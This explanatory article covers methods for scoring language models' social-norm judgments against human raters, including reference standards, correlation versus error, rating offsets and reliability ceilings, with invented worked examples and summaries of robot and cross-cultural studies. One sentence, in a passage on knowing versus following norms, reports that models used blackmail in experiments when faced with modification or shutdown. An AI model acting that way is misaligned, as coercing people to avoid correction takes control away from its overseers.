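# Choosing the human reference standard when scoring language models' agreement with social norms

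## How a model's norm judgments are scored against people

Social norms are the mostly unwritten rules about which behaviour suits which situation, such as that laughing is fine at a party but not at a funeral. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now advise people on such matters, and engineers have begun to use them to plan what robots do in homes and hospitals. Researchers therefore test how well the models know everyday norms. There is no official rulebook, so they compare the models' answers with those of ordinary people. Because people disagree, researchers must choose whether to compare a model with the average answer, a single person, a small group, or the whole spread of opinion. That choice can change whether the same model seems nearly human or far from it.

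### What a study looks like

Scoring uses norm judgments, which are ratings or yes/no answers about how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation. Each pairing of a behaviour with a situation is an item, and each person who judges items is a rater.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) followed the usual steps in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They took their human answers from a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey crossed 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations to make 150 items. Participants rated items on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate), and a typical item drew 54 ratings in each society. The researchers then described the scale to four language models and asked for the average rating that people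 from a given society would give an item. Each question covered one item and one society and requested only a number. They asked each question five times and averaged the replies, because a model can answer the same question differently on each attempt.

Studies of robots use the same method. *Mind Your Manners!* (2020), a dataset of robot actions in domestic scenes, contains 15 opinions per scene on a scale from 1, "very inappropriate", to 5, "very appropriate". In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) reran an earlier user study with language models in place of the participants. The study covers 16 situations, including one in which a robot fails to grasp a box and throws it off the table. People and models rated from 1 to 5 whether the robot should apologise, explain itself, ask for help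 and so on. The researchers gave the models one item per prompt because a model that received the whole questionnaire at once often repeated a single score.

The results fill a table with a row for each item, a column for each rater and one more column for the model. Here is an invented fragment, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| A household robot... | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Human average | Model |
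|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vacuums while the family watches a film | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| greets a guest at the door | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| offers to carry a visitor's bag | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| reads a private message aloud to visitors | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Real tables usually have gaps, because few people will rate hundreds of items. For example, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from participants who had each judged only 50 of the study's 555 American norms.

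In the 90-society survey, students made up 70% of the sample in the average society, and the mean age was 28. Eriksson and colleagues found that the students' averages were almost identical to the full sample's. This is reassuring about the high share of students, but it doesn't show how a nationally representative sample would have answered.

### What the model has to answer

People and models do not always get the same task. Strimling and colleagues asked the models to estimate the group's average rating, while each participant had given a rating. They defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge appropriateness are reporting a shared norm more than their personal taste. That is an assumption about psychology, and some raters surely do report their own taste. A cleaner design gives people and models the same task. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language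 models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, where 320 people also estimated the population's average.

Prompt wording made little difference in the one systematic test of it. For 30 of their items, Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models directly how appropriate the behaviour was in the named society, without the imagined respondents. Three of the four models then tracked the differences between societies slightly better, and the fourth did not improve. All four still understated those differences.

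Scores can be distorted more when people and models judge different material. In the robot study by Wachowiak and colleagues, the original participants watched videos, while the models read short descriptions of them. When the researchers gave frames and dialogue from the videos to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, its agreement with people fell well below that of the text-only version, and it misdescribed half of the scenes. A low score of that kind reflects errors in interpreting the images as well as any ignorance of norms.

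Häggström (2025), commenting on the study of American norms in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, warned against confusing a model's knowledge of norms with its inclination to follow them, since the study dealt only with knowledge. People often break norms they know, and Häggström sees the same gap in models that used blackmail in experiments when faced with modification or shutdown.

### What stands for "people"

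Researchers score the model against a reference standard, which is a summary of the human answers. A real item helps show how the possible standards differ. For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 100 people's judgments of what a companion robot should do in 210 domestic scenes. In one scene, the robot's battery is low and in about 25 minutes it has a task that requires moving around. Of the 17 people who considered whether it should go to its charging dock, 14 marked this as appropriate, two marked it as inappropriate and one left it unmarked. Suppose a model labels docking appropriate.

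The most common standard is the majority answer, or the average where people give ratings, and a model that matches it is scored as right. This standard suits researchers who want to know whether a model can identify the group's prevailing view, but it can rest on very few people. *RobotEQ* (2026), a benchmark of robot behaviour, takes its labels from a majority vote among three annotators. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) had four annotators judge each action and discarded the actions on which agreement was too weak. This makes the labels more dependable but probably makes the test easier, because it removes the cases that divide people.

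Another approach, leave-one-out agreement, is to take one person out of the group, measure how well that person's answers match the average of everyone else's, and compare the model's result with that figure. This shows whether the model matches the group better than an ordinary member does. In the docking scene, the model matched the majority view, which either of the two objectors would have missed. If individuals stray far from the average, a model can beat most of them without being especially accurate.

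Researchers can also compare the model with the combined answers of a panel of several people. Averaging cancels some of each person's quirks, so a panel is harder to match than one person. The model's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that scores as well as the model, which indicates how many people the model could replace for this purpose.

All of these standards reduce disagreement to a single answer at some point. Measuring the disagreement itself requires the response distribution, the share of people who give each possible answer. For docking it is 82% appropriate, 12% inappropriate and 6% unmarked. If a model says "appropriate" on every attempt, its answers show none of this disagreement. To score a model on this standard, researchers need many answers from it, or an estimate of the percentages. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large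 language models* uses a model to generate a hypothetical population and compares its sampled answers with those of real people. The single most likely answer, which Wachowiak and colleagues collected for each item, is not enough for this comparison.

No reference standard can make up for a badly chosen question. In the same low-battery scene, 12 of the 17 people marked keeping someone quiet company as appropriate for the robot, but only one of the 16 who named a valid first choice picked it. A model that recommended quiet company would score well on appropriateness and very poorly on preference. Xu and colleagues therefore assess separately whether the model picks the action a person prefers, whether it avoids actions a person rejects, and whether its answers vary the way people's do.

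### Correlation, error and offset

After choosing a human standard, the researcher needs to measure how closely the model matches it. Four measures are common for ratings. In the formulas below, $m_i$ is the model's rating of item $i$, $h_i$ is the average human rating of that item, $n$ is the number of items, and a bar over a letter marks an average across all items.

The level offset is the average signed difference between the model's ratings and the human averages:

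$$\text{level offset} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - h_i)$$

In the invented fragment above, the differences are +1.0, −0.4, +1.0 and +0.4, so the offset is +0.5, which means the model is half a point too lenient on average.

Mean absolute error drops the signs, so that mistakes in opposite directions no longer cancel:

$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

In the fragment, the error is 0.70 points. Eriksson and colleagues also compute a version that first subtracts the offset, which reflects the model's general leniency, from every difference. This lowers the error to 0.50. Errors in scale points are not directly comparable between studies that use different scales, because 0.70 points is 18% of the distance from 1 to 5 but only 8% of the distance from 0 to 9.

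Pearson correlation, usually written $r$, expresses how closely the model's ratings and the human averages follow a straight line when one plots them against each other:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation ranges from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). For the fragment, it is 0.85. Adding one point to all the model's ratings would not change the correlation, nor would stretching them proportionally away from their average.

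Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The researcher replaces each rating with its place in the order from least to most appropriate and correlates the places. If no two items tie, this simplifies to

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s place in the model's order and its place in the human order. The invented model swaps the top two items, preferring the offer to carry the bag to the greeting, and scores 0.80. Spearman correlation suits a researcher who trusts the order of the ratings but doubts that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5.

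A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's ratings and still be far from them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, who compared two older OpenAI models with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' predictions correlated highly with the averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. In the robot study by Wachowiak and colleagues, GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings but rated two kinds of communication 1.8 points higher than people did, on a scale only four points long.

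The choice of measure can also change which model scores best. Eriksson and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average correlation across the 150 items within a society, at 0.87, against 0.83 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude had the lower mean absolute error, at 0.68 points against 0.85 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 matched Claude's correlation to two decimals but had the largest error of the four models, 0.93 points, partly because it rated behaviour 0.64 points too harshly on average, compared with 0.19 for Claude. So the lenient bias of GPT-4 in the robot study does not hold for all language models.

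The correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 were calculated across items within a society, and they show that the models can tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour there. The same researchers also took one item at a time and correlated across societies, to test whether the models could identify where people object to a behaviour more. Those correlations averaged only 0.23 to 0.33. Unless otherwise stated, correlations below are across items within one population.

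### An invented example with known answers

The true average for an item is the average rating it would get if everyone in the population judged it. A real study gives only the average among its participants, so this section uses an invented example in which the true averages are known. In the example, 40 people each rate the same 100 robot behaviours from 1 to 5.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Behaviours (items) | 100 |
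| Raters, each judging every item | 40 |
| Standard deviation of the true item averages | 0.80 |
| Variance of individual ratings around the true averages | 0.96 |
| Single-rater reliability | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation of the model's ratings | 0.80 |
| Correlation of the model's ratings with the true averages | 0.90 |
| Level offset of the model | +1.0 |

The standard deviation measures spread, and the variance is its square. Behaviours therefore typically differ from one another by 0.80 points, while one person's rating of a behaviour is typically about a point away from its true average. Single-rater reliability is the expected correlation, across items, between two randomly chosen raters, and 0.40 means that two people agree only moderately about which behaviours are better than others. The model orders the behaviours very well, and its ratings are spread exactly as widely as the true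 averages, but they are a full point too high. An offset of that size is plausible, given that GPT-4 added 1.8 points for some robot behaviours.

The example does not account for the ends of the scale. A model that rates behaviours one point too high cannot do so for a behaviour that people already rate at 4.5, because the scale stops at 5. The invented ratings may run past the end, but real ratings bunch up there, which would reduce the offset and distort the spread.

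## Agreement with the average human rating

Against the average ratings of the 40 people, the model in the invented example does very well on correlation and badly on absolute error.

### Two scores for one model

Even an average of 40 ratings contains some noise. One person's ratings vary around the true averages with a variance of 0.96, and averaging over 40 people cuts this to 0.96/40 = 0.024. The variance of the 40-person averages across behaviours is therefore 0.64 + 0.024 = 0.664, of which 0.64 comes from real differences between behaviours. The model's ratings correlate at 0.90 with the true averages, and the added noise lowers this only a little:

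$$r = 0.90 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.64}{0.664}} \approx 0.88$$

For the mean absolute error, leave the offset aside at first. The differences between the model's ratings and the human averages then have a variance of

$$0.64 + 0.664 - 2 \times (0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.80) = 0.152$$

and so a standard deviation of 0.39. If the differences follow a bell curve around zero, their average size is about 0.80 times that, or 0.31 points. With the offset restored, nearly every difference is positive and the error is about 1.00 point.

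Only the error changes with the model's level or spread:

| Version of the model | Correlation with the 40-person average | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one point too high | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Offset removed | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Offset removed, spread widened from 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Offset removed, spread narrowed from 0.80 to 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Same rating for everything, equal to the overall human average | undefined | 0.65 |

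The last row shows why absolute error is not enough on its own. A program that gives every behaviour the same middling rating does not distinguish better behaviours from worse ones, yet its error of 0.65 is lower than the original model's 1.00. Its correlation is undefined because its ratings do not vary. Wachowiak and colleagues had this problem in their first robot study, where they could not calculate any correlations for the base version of GPT-3 because it gave every scenario the same score.

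Absolute error also favours ratings near the middle over extreme ones when a model is uncertain. The widened and narrowed versions are both 0.40 points away from the correct spread, but the narrowed one has the smaller error.

Squared errors show where the trouble lies, because they split exactly into three parts. If $s_m$ and $s_h$ are the standard deviations of the model's ratings and the human averages, then

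$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i-h_i)^2 = (\bar m-\bar h)^2 + (s_m-s_h)^2 + 2\,s_m s_h\,(1-r)$$

The terms on the right are the squared offset, the mismatch in spread, and the error that remains because the model's ratings and the average human ratings are not perfectly correlated. In the example they are 1.000, 0.000 and 0.152, so the offset accounts for 87% of the squared error. The correlation $r$ appears only in the last term.

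This split is useful because some errors are easier to correct than others. With a modest set of human ratings, an engineer can estimate a constant offset and subtract it, and can correct a wrong spread almost as easily. But shifting or rescaling the model's ratings won't help if the model puts the behaviours in the wrong order, so a high correlation is a good sign for anyone who plans to recalibrate the model first.

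Without recalibration, the offset can cause serious mistakes when a system acts on the model's ratings. Suppose the true averages centre on 3, the middle of the scale, and a household robot does anything that the model rates above 3. People would rate about half the behaviours above 3 on average, but the robot would carry out 89% of all the behaviours. If the robot instead picked the highest-rated of several options, a constant offset would not change its choice.

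### What a high correlation can miss

Real models often have the wrong spread as well as the wrong level. According to Ohio State University, the two OpenAI models in Grizzard's study tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. Across the 60 situations, one model used only nine distinct scores and the other 16, whereas the human averages took 57 different values.

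Some of that last gap arises because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere between two whole numbers. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different. Correlation is not very sensitive to this coarseness. In the study of American norms, Strimling and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings of 555 scenarios, a correlation of about 0.94. When they rounded every estimate to the nearest whole number, the explained variance fell only to 88%.

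The choice of items affects the correlation too. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a study by Dillion and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. The scenarios ranged from mild misconduct, such as yelling at a server, to severe acts, such as harming another person. With a range that wide, a model can achieve a high correlation by getting the obvious differences right.

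Suppose the researcher in the running example drops the clear cases, so that the true averages spread half as widely, while the model's mistakes stay the same size. The model's correlation with the 40-person average falls from 0.88 to 0.67, but its error without the offset stays at 0.31. The correlation falls because the remaining behaviours are harder to tell apart, not because the model has become worse at judging any given behaviour. Correlations from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless their items vary about equally in appropriateness.

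Neither measure reflects disagreement among the raters. An average of 3 can come from 40 people who all answered 3, or from 20 who answered 1 and 20 who answered 5. A model that answers 3 gets a perfect score in both cases, even though nobody in the second group chose 3. Real responses can also be widely split. In the companion-robot scenes that Xu and colleagues collected, the most popular first choice in each scene accounted for only 49.1% of people's first choices overall, so a model that picked the most popular option in every scene would still miss about half of the individual preferences.

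### Robots, humans and the difference between them

In 2024, Wachowiak and colleagues repeated three robot studies with language models. Their work is now mainly of historical interest as a test of those models, since GPT-4 and the older models they used are long out of date, but it is still useful as a lesson in scoring. The original studies had 186, 126 and 239 participants.

In the first study, about how a robot should communicate, GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.82, well above GPT-3.5 (0.54) and the larger of two LLaMA-2 models (0.42). The researchers calculated a separate correlation for each kind of communication across the 16 situations. GPT-4's correlation was 0.89 for saying what is happening and 0.78 for announcing the next action.

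GPT-4 rated those same two kinds of communication 1.8 points too high on the five-point scale. It gave a 5 to the situations where people most wanted such information, but it also gave a 4 to many others that people often rated between 1 and 3.

Each correlation covered only one kind of communication, so it could not reflect a bias that shifted all ratings of that kind equally. But a robot has to choose between kinds. Suppose people rate silence at 3.0 and an announcement at 2.5. A model that matches them on silence but adds 1.8 points to announcements will rate the announcement at 4.3, and a robot that follows the model will talk when people would rather it kept quiet. Subtracting the model's average offset from every rating would not solve this, because the bias differs between the options.

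In the second study, people judged how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were. Some participants read about a robot and others about a human. GPT-4's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.83. It fell only to 0.81 when the researchers reworded the descriptions to check whether the model had memorised the published answers. For desirability, the correlation was 0.86 when the actor was a robot and 0.85 when it was a human. GPT-4 nevertheless rated robot behaviour as more desirable than people did, by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

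The third study used behaviours that people judge differently depending on whether a robot or a human performs them. The researchers calculated the difference between the two ratings of each behaviour and compared GPT-4's differences with people's. For desirability, the correlation was 0.20.

The fall from 0.86 to 0.20 shows that good agreement across items is weak evidence of agreement on a contrast. The models tended to give a behaviour the same score whoever performed it. The size of the fall does not measure how much harder the contrast is, because the third study used different behaviours and a difference between two noisy averages is noisier than either of them.

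High agreement scores can hide a model's failure to distinguish robots from humans. A model that reproduced people's average ratings of human behaviour perfectly and reused them for robots would score 1.00 for humans. It would also score well for robots, because a behaviour that is kind or cruel in a human is usually kind or cruel in a robot too. But its difference between robot and human would be zero for every behaviour, so it would give no information about how people judge robots differently from humans, which may be what a robotics researcher cares about most.

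Newer models can also agree with people on one question and fail on another. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) had models fill in standard questionnaires about a conversation from the robot's point of view. Their ratings of engagement were valid, but they systematically failed, across models, on feelings such as strangeness. One part used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a small humanoid robot, with a sample of only four. These ratings concern an experience more than a norm, but they are another reason to report each question separately before averaging the scores.

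### The same norms in 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues ran a much larger test of contrasts, using differences between societies. They had survey averages for 13,468 of the 13,500 possible combinations of 90 societies and 150 scenarios, and they obtained an estimate from each of four models for every combination. They queried GPT-5 first and treated its results as exploratory. Before querying GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they publicly registered predictions that the models would understate the differences between societies and would identify those differences better for behaviours that people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models.

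The models did far better at comparing scenarios within one society than at comparing societies on one scenario:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Within a society, across scenarios** | | | | |
| Correlation with the averages | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Share of individual respondents further from the average than the model | 55% | 46% | 82% | 58% |
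| **For one scenario, across societies** | | | | |
| Spread of the model's estimates, as a share of the surveyed spread | 49% | 43% | 47% | 47% |
| Correlation with the averages | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

Within a society, the models do fairly well, with errors of 14% to 19% of the scale's length. For comparison, the researchers measured how far each respondent's ratings were from the average of the other respondents in the same society. On average across societies, Claude's ratings were closer to the human average than those of 82% of respondents. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 46%, lowered by its tendency to rate everything too harshly. These shares ranged across societies from 17% to 99% for Claude and from 2% to 92% for GPT-5.4. The researchers caution against using them to rank the models' abilities because the models ran with different reasoning settings.

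The models' estimates vary less than half as much across societies as the survey averages do. They also often follow the wrong pattern, with correlations below 0.30 in 49% to 66% of scenarios, depending on the model. Noise explains only a small part of this. After correcting for it, the average correlations rise only to between 0.26 and 0.40, and the estimates still vary only 47% to 54% as much as the survey averages.

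Claude comes closest to the local average by a wide margin and has the lowest correlation across societies. Both can be true because much of what a person needs to know about local norms is the same everywhere. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), which describes the survey, reports that norms vary far more between situations than between societies. A model that has learned that people should not sing at a funeral or shout in a library will be roughly right in most of the world.

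A small calculation shows how far such general knowledge can go. Suppose the worldwide averages of the scenarios have a standard deviation of 1.0, and each society departs from them by a typical 0.5 points per scenario in its own way. A model that ignored the name of the society and always gave the worldwide average would have a correlation within each society of

$$\frac{1.0}{\sqrt{1.0^2+0.5^2}} \approx 0.89$$

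Its estimates would be the same for every society. These inputs are invented, so 0.89 is not a benchmark for the actual models. But the example shows that a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 within a society is no evidence that a model has learned anything specific to that society. A researcher who wants that evidence should at least check whether the model does better than the average of the other 89 societies.

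The models' estimates vary too little from one society to another but too much from one scenario to another, with a spread across scenarios 1.33 to 1.58 times that of the survey averages. No single recalibration could fix both problems, because stretching all the estimates to bring out the cultural differences would also exaggerate the differences between scenarios even more.

Some of this mismatch may come from the survey. Its attention check told participants to tick both "very interested" and "extremely interested", and only 15,599 of the 25,422 passed. Random answers pull the average towards the middle of the scale. If everyone who failed the check had answered at random, the survey averages would spread only 61% as widely as those of attentive people, and a perfect model would appear to exaggerate by a factor of 1.6. Failing one attention check is weak evidence of random answering, so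 the true effect is probably much smaller.

The pass rate also varied widely between societies, which could create apparent cultural differences unrelated to norms. Eriksson and colleagues report in their paper on the survey that their main findings about values and norms held among the participants who passed. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to have produced most of the cultural pattern, but this doesn't show how the language models would have scored against attentive participants alone.

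### Where the models find the differences

The correlation across societies varied widely around its average, depending on the behaviour. For GPT-5, it was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar conduct, so the models' training text may cover those differences better. They regard this explanation as provisional because the survey covered just 15 behaviours.

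To test whether the English prompts explained these results, the researchers repeated part of the study in the language of each local survey, with 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and between 22% and 69% of the missing spread was restored. However, larger differences between societies are not always more accurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation cannot explain the difference between their survey results. None of the four models reproduced that difference, in English or in Arabic.

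The models also estimated changes in the ratings over time poorly. A survey from 2000 to 2003 had collected comparable ratings for 26 of the societies and 120 of the scenarios. The researchers had the models estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, and compared the estimated changes with the measured ones. The correlation between the two was 0.46 for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT-5, 0.23 for Claude and zero for GPT-5.4.

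Much of that modest success came from listening to music on headphones, which has become far more acceptable as portable players and phones have spread. Without the ten headphone scenarios, Gemini's correlation fell to 0.35, and the other three models' correlations were at or slightly below zero. This is a demanding test because the measured changes in most norms were small. Still, a model that describes today's norms well may be of little use for learning how they have changed.

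### Whose average it is

A researcher who does not name a population in the prompt still chooses one by default. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. The ratings from Claude, the fourth model, were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second.

Each model's default ratings resemble its picture of America more than they resemble the views of actual Americans. When the default ratings were compared with the survey responses, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90 in closeness. If a researcher scores such ratings against a sample from, say, Vietnam, a low score could mean that the model has not learned Vietnamese norms, or only that it was not prompted to use them.

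Scores still differ between societies when the reference population is named. Depending on the model, the average correlation within a society was 0.86 to 0.91 in the West and 0.76 to 0.79 in Africa. This gap may reflect a Western bias, but averages in less developed societies also tended to vary less between scenarios, and a narrower range makes a high correlation harder to reach, as in the invented example. The researchers found a similar gap in absolute errors, which were smaller in more developed societies even after they removed each society's offset. Most of that gap, and for some models all of it, disappeared once they accounted for how widely a society's averages varied and how unusual its norms were. Development and variation are so closely correlated in these data that the analysis cannot fully separate their effects.

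A more basic objection is that the survey does not represent the 90 societies. Local teams recruited convenience samples by email, through social media and through survey companies, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match national populations. If a sample consists mainly of young students, a model that gives a good estimate for the whole country loses marks because the sample differs from the population.

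The researchers tested the most obvious version of this objection by replacing "people" with "university students" in GPT-5's prompt and examining the 54 societies with enough student respondents. If the mismatch explained the weak results, the new estimates should have agreed much better with the students' averages. The average correlation across societies rose only from 0.28 to 0.30, even though the estimates had changed noticeably (the old and new ones correlated at only 0.73).

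This is good evidence that the high share of students did not cause GPT-5's poor performance. The close match between the students' averages and the full sample's is less persuasive, because students supplied most of the full sample's ratings. A comparison between students and everyone else would be stronger evidence. The paper on the survey includes such a comparison for moral values, where the differences were negligible, but not for the norms themselves.

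Samples of this kind can also include too many people who are urban, highly educated or often online, which the student check does not address. The best available evidence comes from comparing some of the participants' values with those in nationally representative surveys. Across roughly 70 societies, the correlation was 0.85 for belief in God, 0.74 for views on gender equality and 0.73 for acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. The samples therefore reflect real differences between countries, but it is unknown whether they do so equally well for norms about eating on a bus or crying at work.

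How much this matters depends on what the score is for. The samples seem good enough for the general finding that these models understate cultural differences, because the shortfall is large and appears in all four models. They are a weaker basis for decisions about a particular product. A company making a care robot for people over 80 would learn little from a model's agreement with participants whose average age was 28. It would do better to collect ratings from the people who will live with the robot.

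## Inter-rater reliability and the highest score a model can reach

Even when a study recruits the right kind of people, its average ratings depend partly on which of them take part. Suppose the care-robot company asks 40 of its future users to rate a set of behaviours, and then asks 40 others. The two sets of averages will differ a little. Because of this variation, even a model that predicted the true average rating of every behaviour would not correlate perfectly with the study's averages. Researchers can calculate the size of this shortfall. Without that figure, a correlation of 0.73 is hard to interpret, because it could come from a mediocre model or from a very good model compared with a small group of raters.

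### The two parts of a rating

The calculation starts by splitting each rating into two parts. If $y_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $j$ gives item $i$, then

$$y_{ij} = t_i + e_{ij}$$

where $t_i$ is the item's true average and $e_{ij}$ is the amount by which this person's rating deviates from it. Write $\sigma_t^2$ for the variance of the true averages across items and $\sigma_e^2$ for the variance of the deviations. In the running example, these are 0.64 and 0.96.

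Single-rater reliability is the share of the variance in individual ratings that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.64+0.96} = 0.40$$

In ICC(1,1), ICC stands for intraclass correlation. The first 1 marks the simplest version, which assumes that raters are interchangeable, and the second 1 means that it applies to one person's ratings. ICC(1,1) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items' true averages. This share equals the expected correlation between two raters because the true averages are all that their ratings have in common.

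Averaging the ratings of $k$ people divides the variance of the deviations by $k$, so the reliability of the mean is

$$\text{ICC}(1,k) = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/k}$$

For 40 raters, the reliability of the average rating is 0.64/0.664 = 0.964. If another 40 people from the same population rated the same behaviours, their averages should correlate at about 0.964 with those of the first 40.

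The Spearman–Brown formula goes straight from one reliability to the other. Writing $\rho_1$ for single-rater reliability and $\rho_k$ for the reliability of the mean of $k$ raters,

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

With three raters, the running example gives (3 × 0.40)/(1 + 2 × 0.40) = 0.667. The formula assumes that the raters' deviations are independent. If the raters are friends who discussed the questions beforehand, adding raters helps less than the formula predicts.

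### Why the ceiling is a square root

Now take a perfect predictor, whose rating of each item is exactly $t_i$. The sampled human average $h_i$ equals $t_i$ plus some leftover noise. Since the noise is unrelated to $t_i$, the covariance between the predictor and the sampled average is just $\sigma_t^2$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/k}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/k}} = \sqrt{\text{ICC}(1,k)}$$

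The reliability ceiling, the highest score a model can reach, is higher than the reliability itself. Researchers measure reliability by correlating the averages of two groups of people, and both sets of averages are noisy. A perfect predictor has no noise, so its correlation with one group's averages is higher.

An imperfect model loses the same proportion. Its expected correlation with the sampled averages is its correlation with the true averages multiplied by the ceiling. The model in the running example correlates at 0.90 with the true averages, so its observed score depends on how many people the researcher asks:

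| Raters per behaviour | Reliability of the mean | Ceiling | Model's expected correlation | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.632 | 0.57 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.816 | 0.73 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.842 | 0.918 | 0.83 | 90% |
| 40 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.88 | 90% |

The model is equally good in every row. A researcher who compared the 0.73 from a study with three raters to the 0.88 from a study with 40 would wrongly conclude that the model did worse in the first study. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling, which statisticians call correcting for attenuation, recovers the 0.90.

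The correction is valid only if the model's errors are unrelated to the chance deviations of the people in the sample. A language model that has memorised a study's published averages can score above the ceiling, because those averages include the sample's noise. Scores can also exceed the ceiling by luck when a study has few items, because the ceiling is an estimate of an expected value.

The ceiling applies only to correlation, whereas absolute error has a minimum above zero. In the running example, even a perfect predictor would have a mean absolute error of about 0.12 points against the averages of 40 people and about 0.45 points against the averages of three.

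### Estimating reliability from real ratings

Researchers in a real study don't know the true variances, so they estimate them from the table of ratings. The fragment at the start, with four robot behaviours and five raters, is small enough to work through by hand.

First, take the variance among the five ratings of each behaviour. The four values are 0.5, 0.8, 1.7 and 0.8, and their average, 0.95, is the within-item mean square $W$. Next, take the variance of the four human averages, which is 1.6, and multiply it by the number of raters. This gives the between-item mean square $B$, 8.0. The estimates are then

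$$\text{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{B-W}{B+(k-1)W} = \frac{7.05}{11.8} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{ICC}(1,k) = \frac{B-W}{B} = \frac{7.05}{8.0} \approx 0.88$$

The ceiling is the square root of 0.88, or 0.94. (With only four items, these estimates are far too uncertain for real use.)

However, this version of the ICC underestimates reliability for that table. Raters 2 and 5 gave an average of 2.0 across the four behaviours, while raters 3 and 4 gave 3.5, so some raters are more lenient than others. Because all five judged every behaviour, their leniency shifts all the human averages equally and cannot lower a correlation. A "two-way" ICC removes these differences in leniency first. The remaining mean square is then 0.50 instead of 0.95, the reliability of the mean rises to 0.94, and the ceiling rises to 0.97. The simpler version is right when different people judge different items, because a behaviour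 can then get a high average just because its raters were lenient. The running example avoids the issue by assuming that all raters are equally lenient overall.

Another approach is to split the raters at random into two halves, average each half's ratings and correlate the two sets of averages. The result is the reliability of a group half the size, so the researcher applies the Spearman–Brown formula with $k = 2$ to get the reliability of the whole group. Repeating this over many random splits makes the estimate more stable.

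The two approaches should agree, and they did in *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), which used both. The study was about word meaning, not norms, but the statistics are the same. Its 921 participants rated how strongly a property such as motion applies to a word such as "bus", either on its own or in a sentence. With eight ratings per item, the ceilings were between 0.85 and 0.92, and the split-half method gave values within 0.005 of these.

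The same study shows that reliability can be lower without people disagreeing more. Single-rater reliability was 0.40 for words on their own but only 0.24 in sentences written to strengthen the property ("The bus sped down the highway"). The variance among people rating the same item was similar, at about 2.9 for isolated words and 2.8 in the sentences, but the variance of the true averages fell from about 1.9 to 0.9. The sentences had pushed most items towards the top of the scale, so the items differed less from one another. Kolling and colleagues suggest that people vary more in how they interpret words in context, but for these sentences their figures point to the smaller differences between items as the reason reliability fell.

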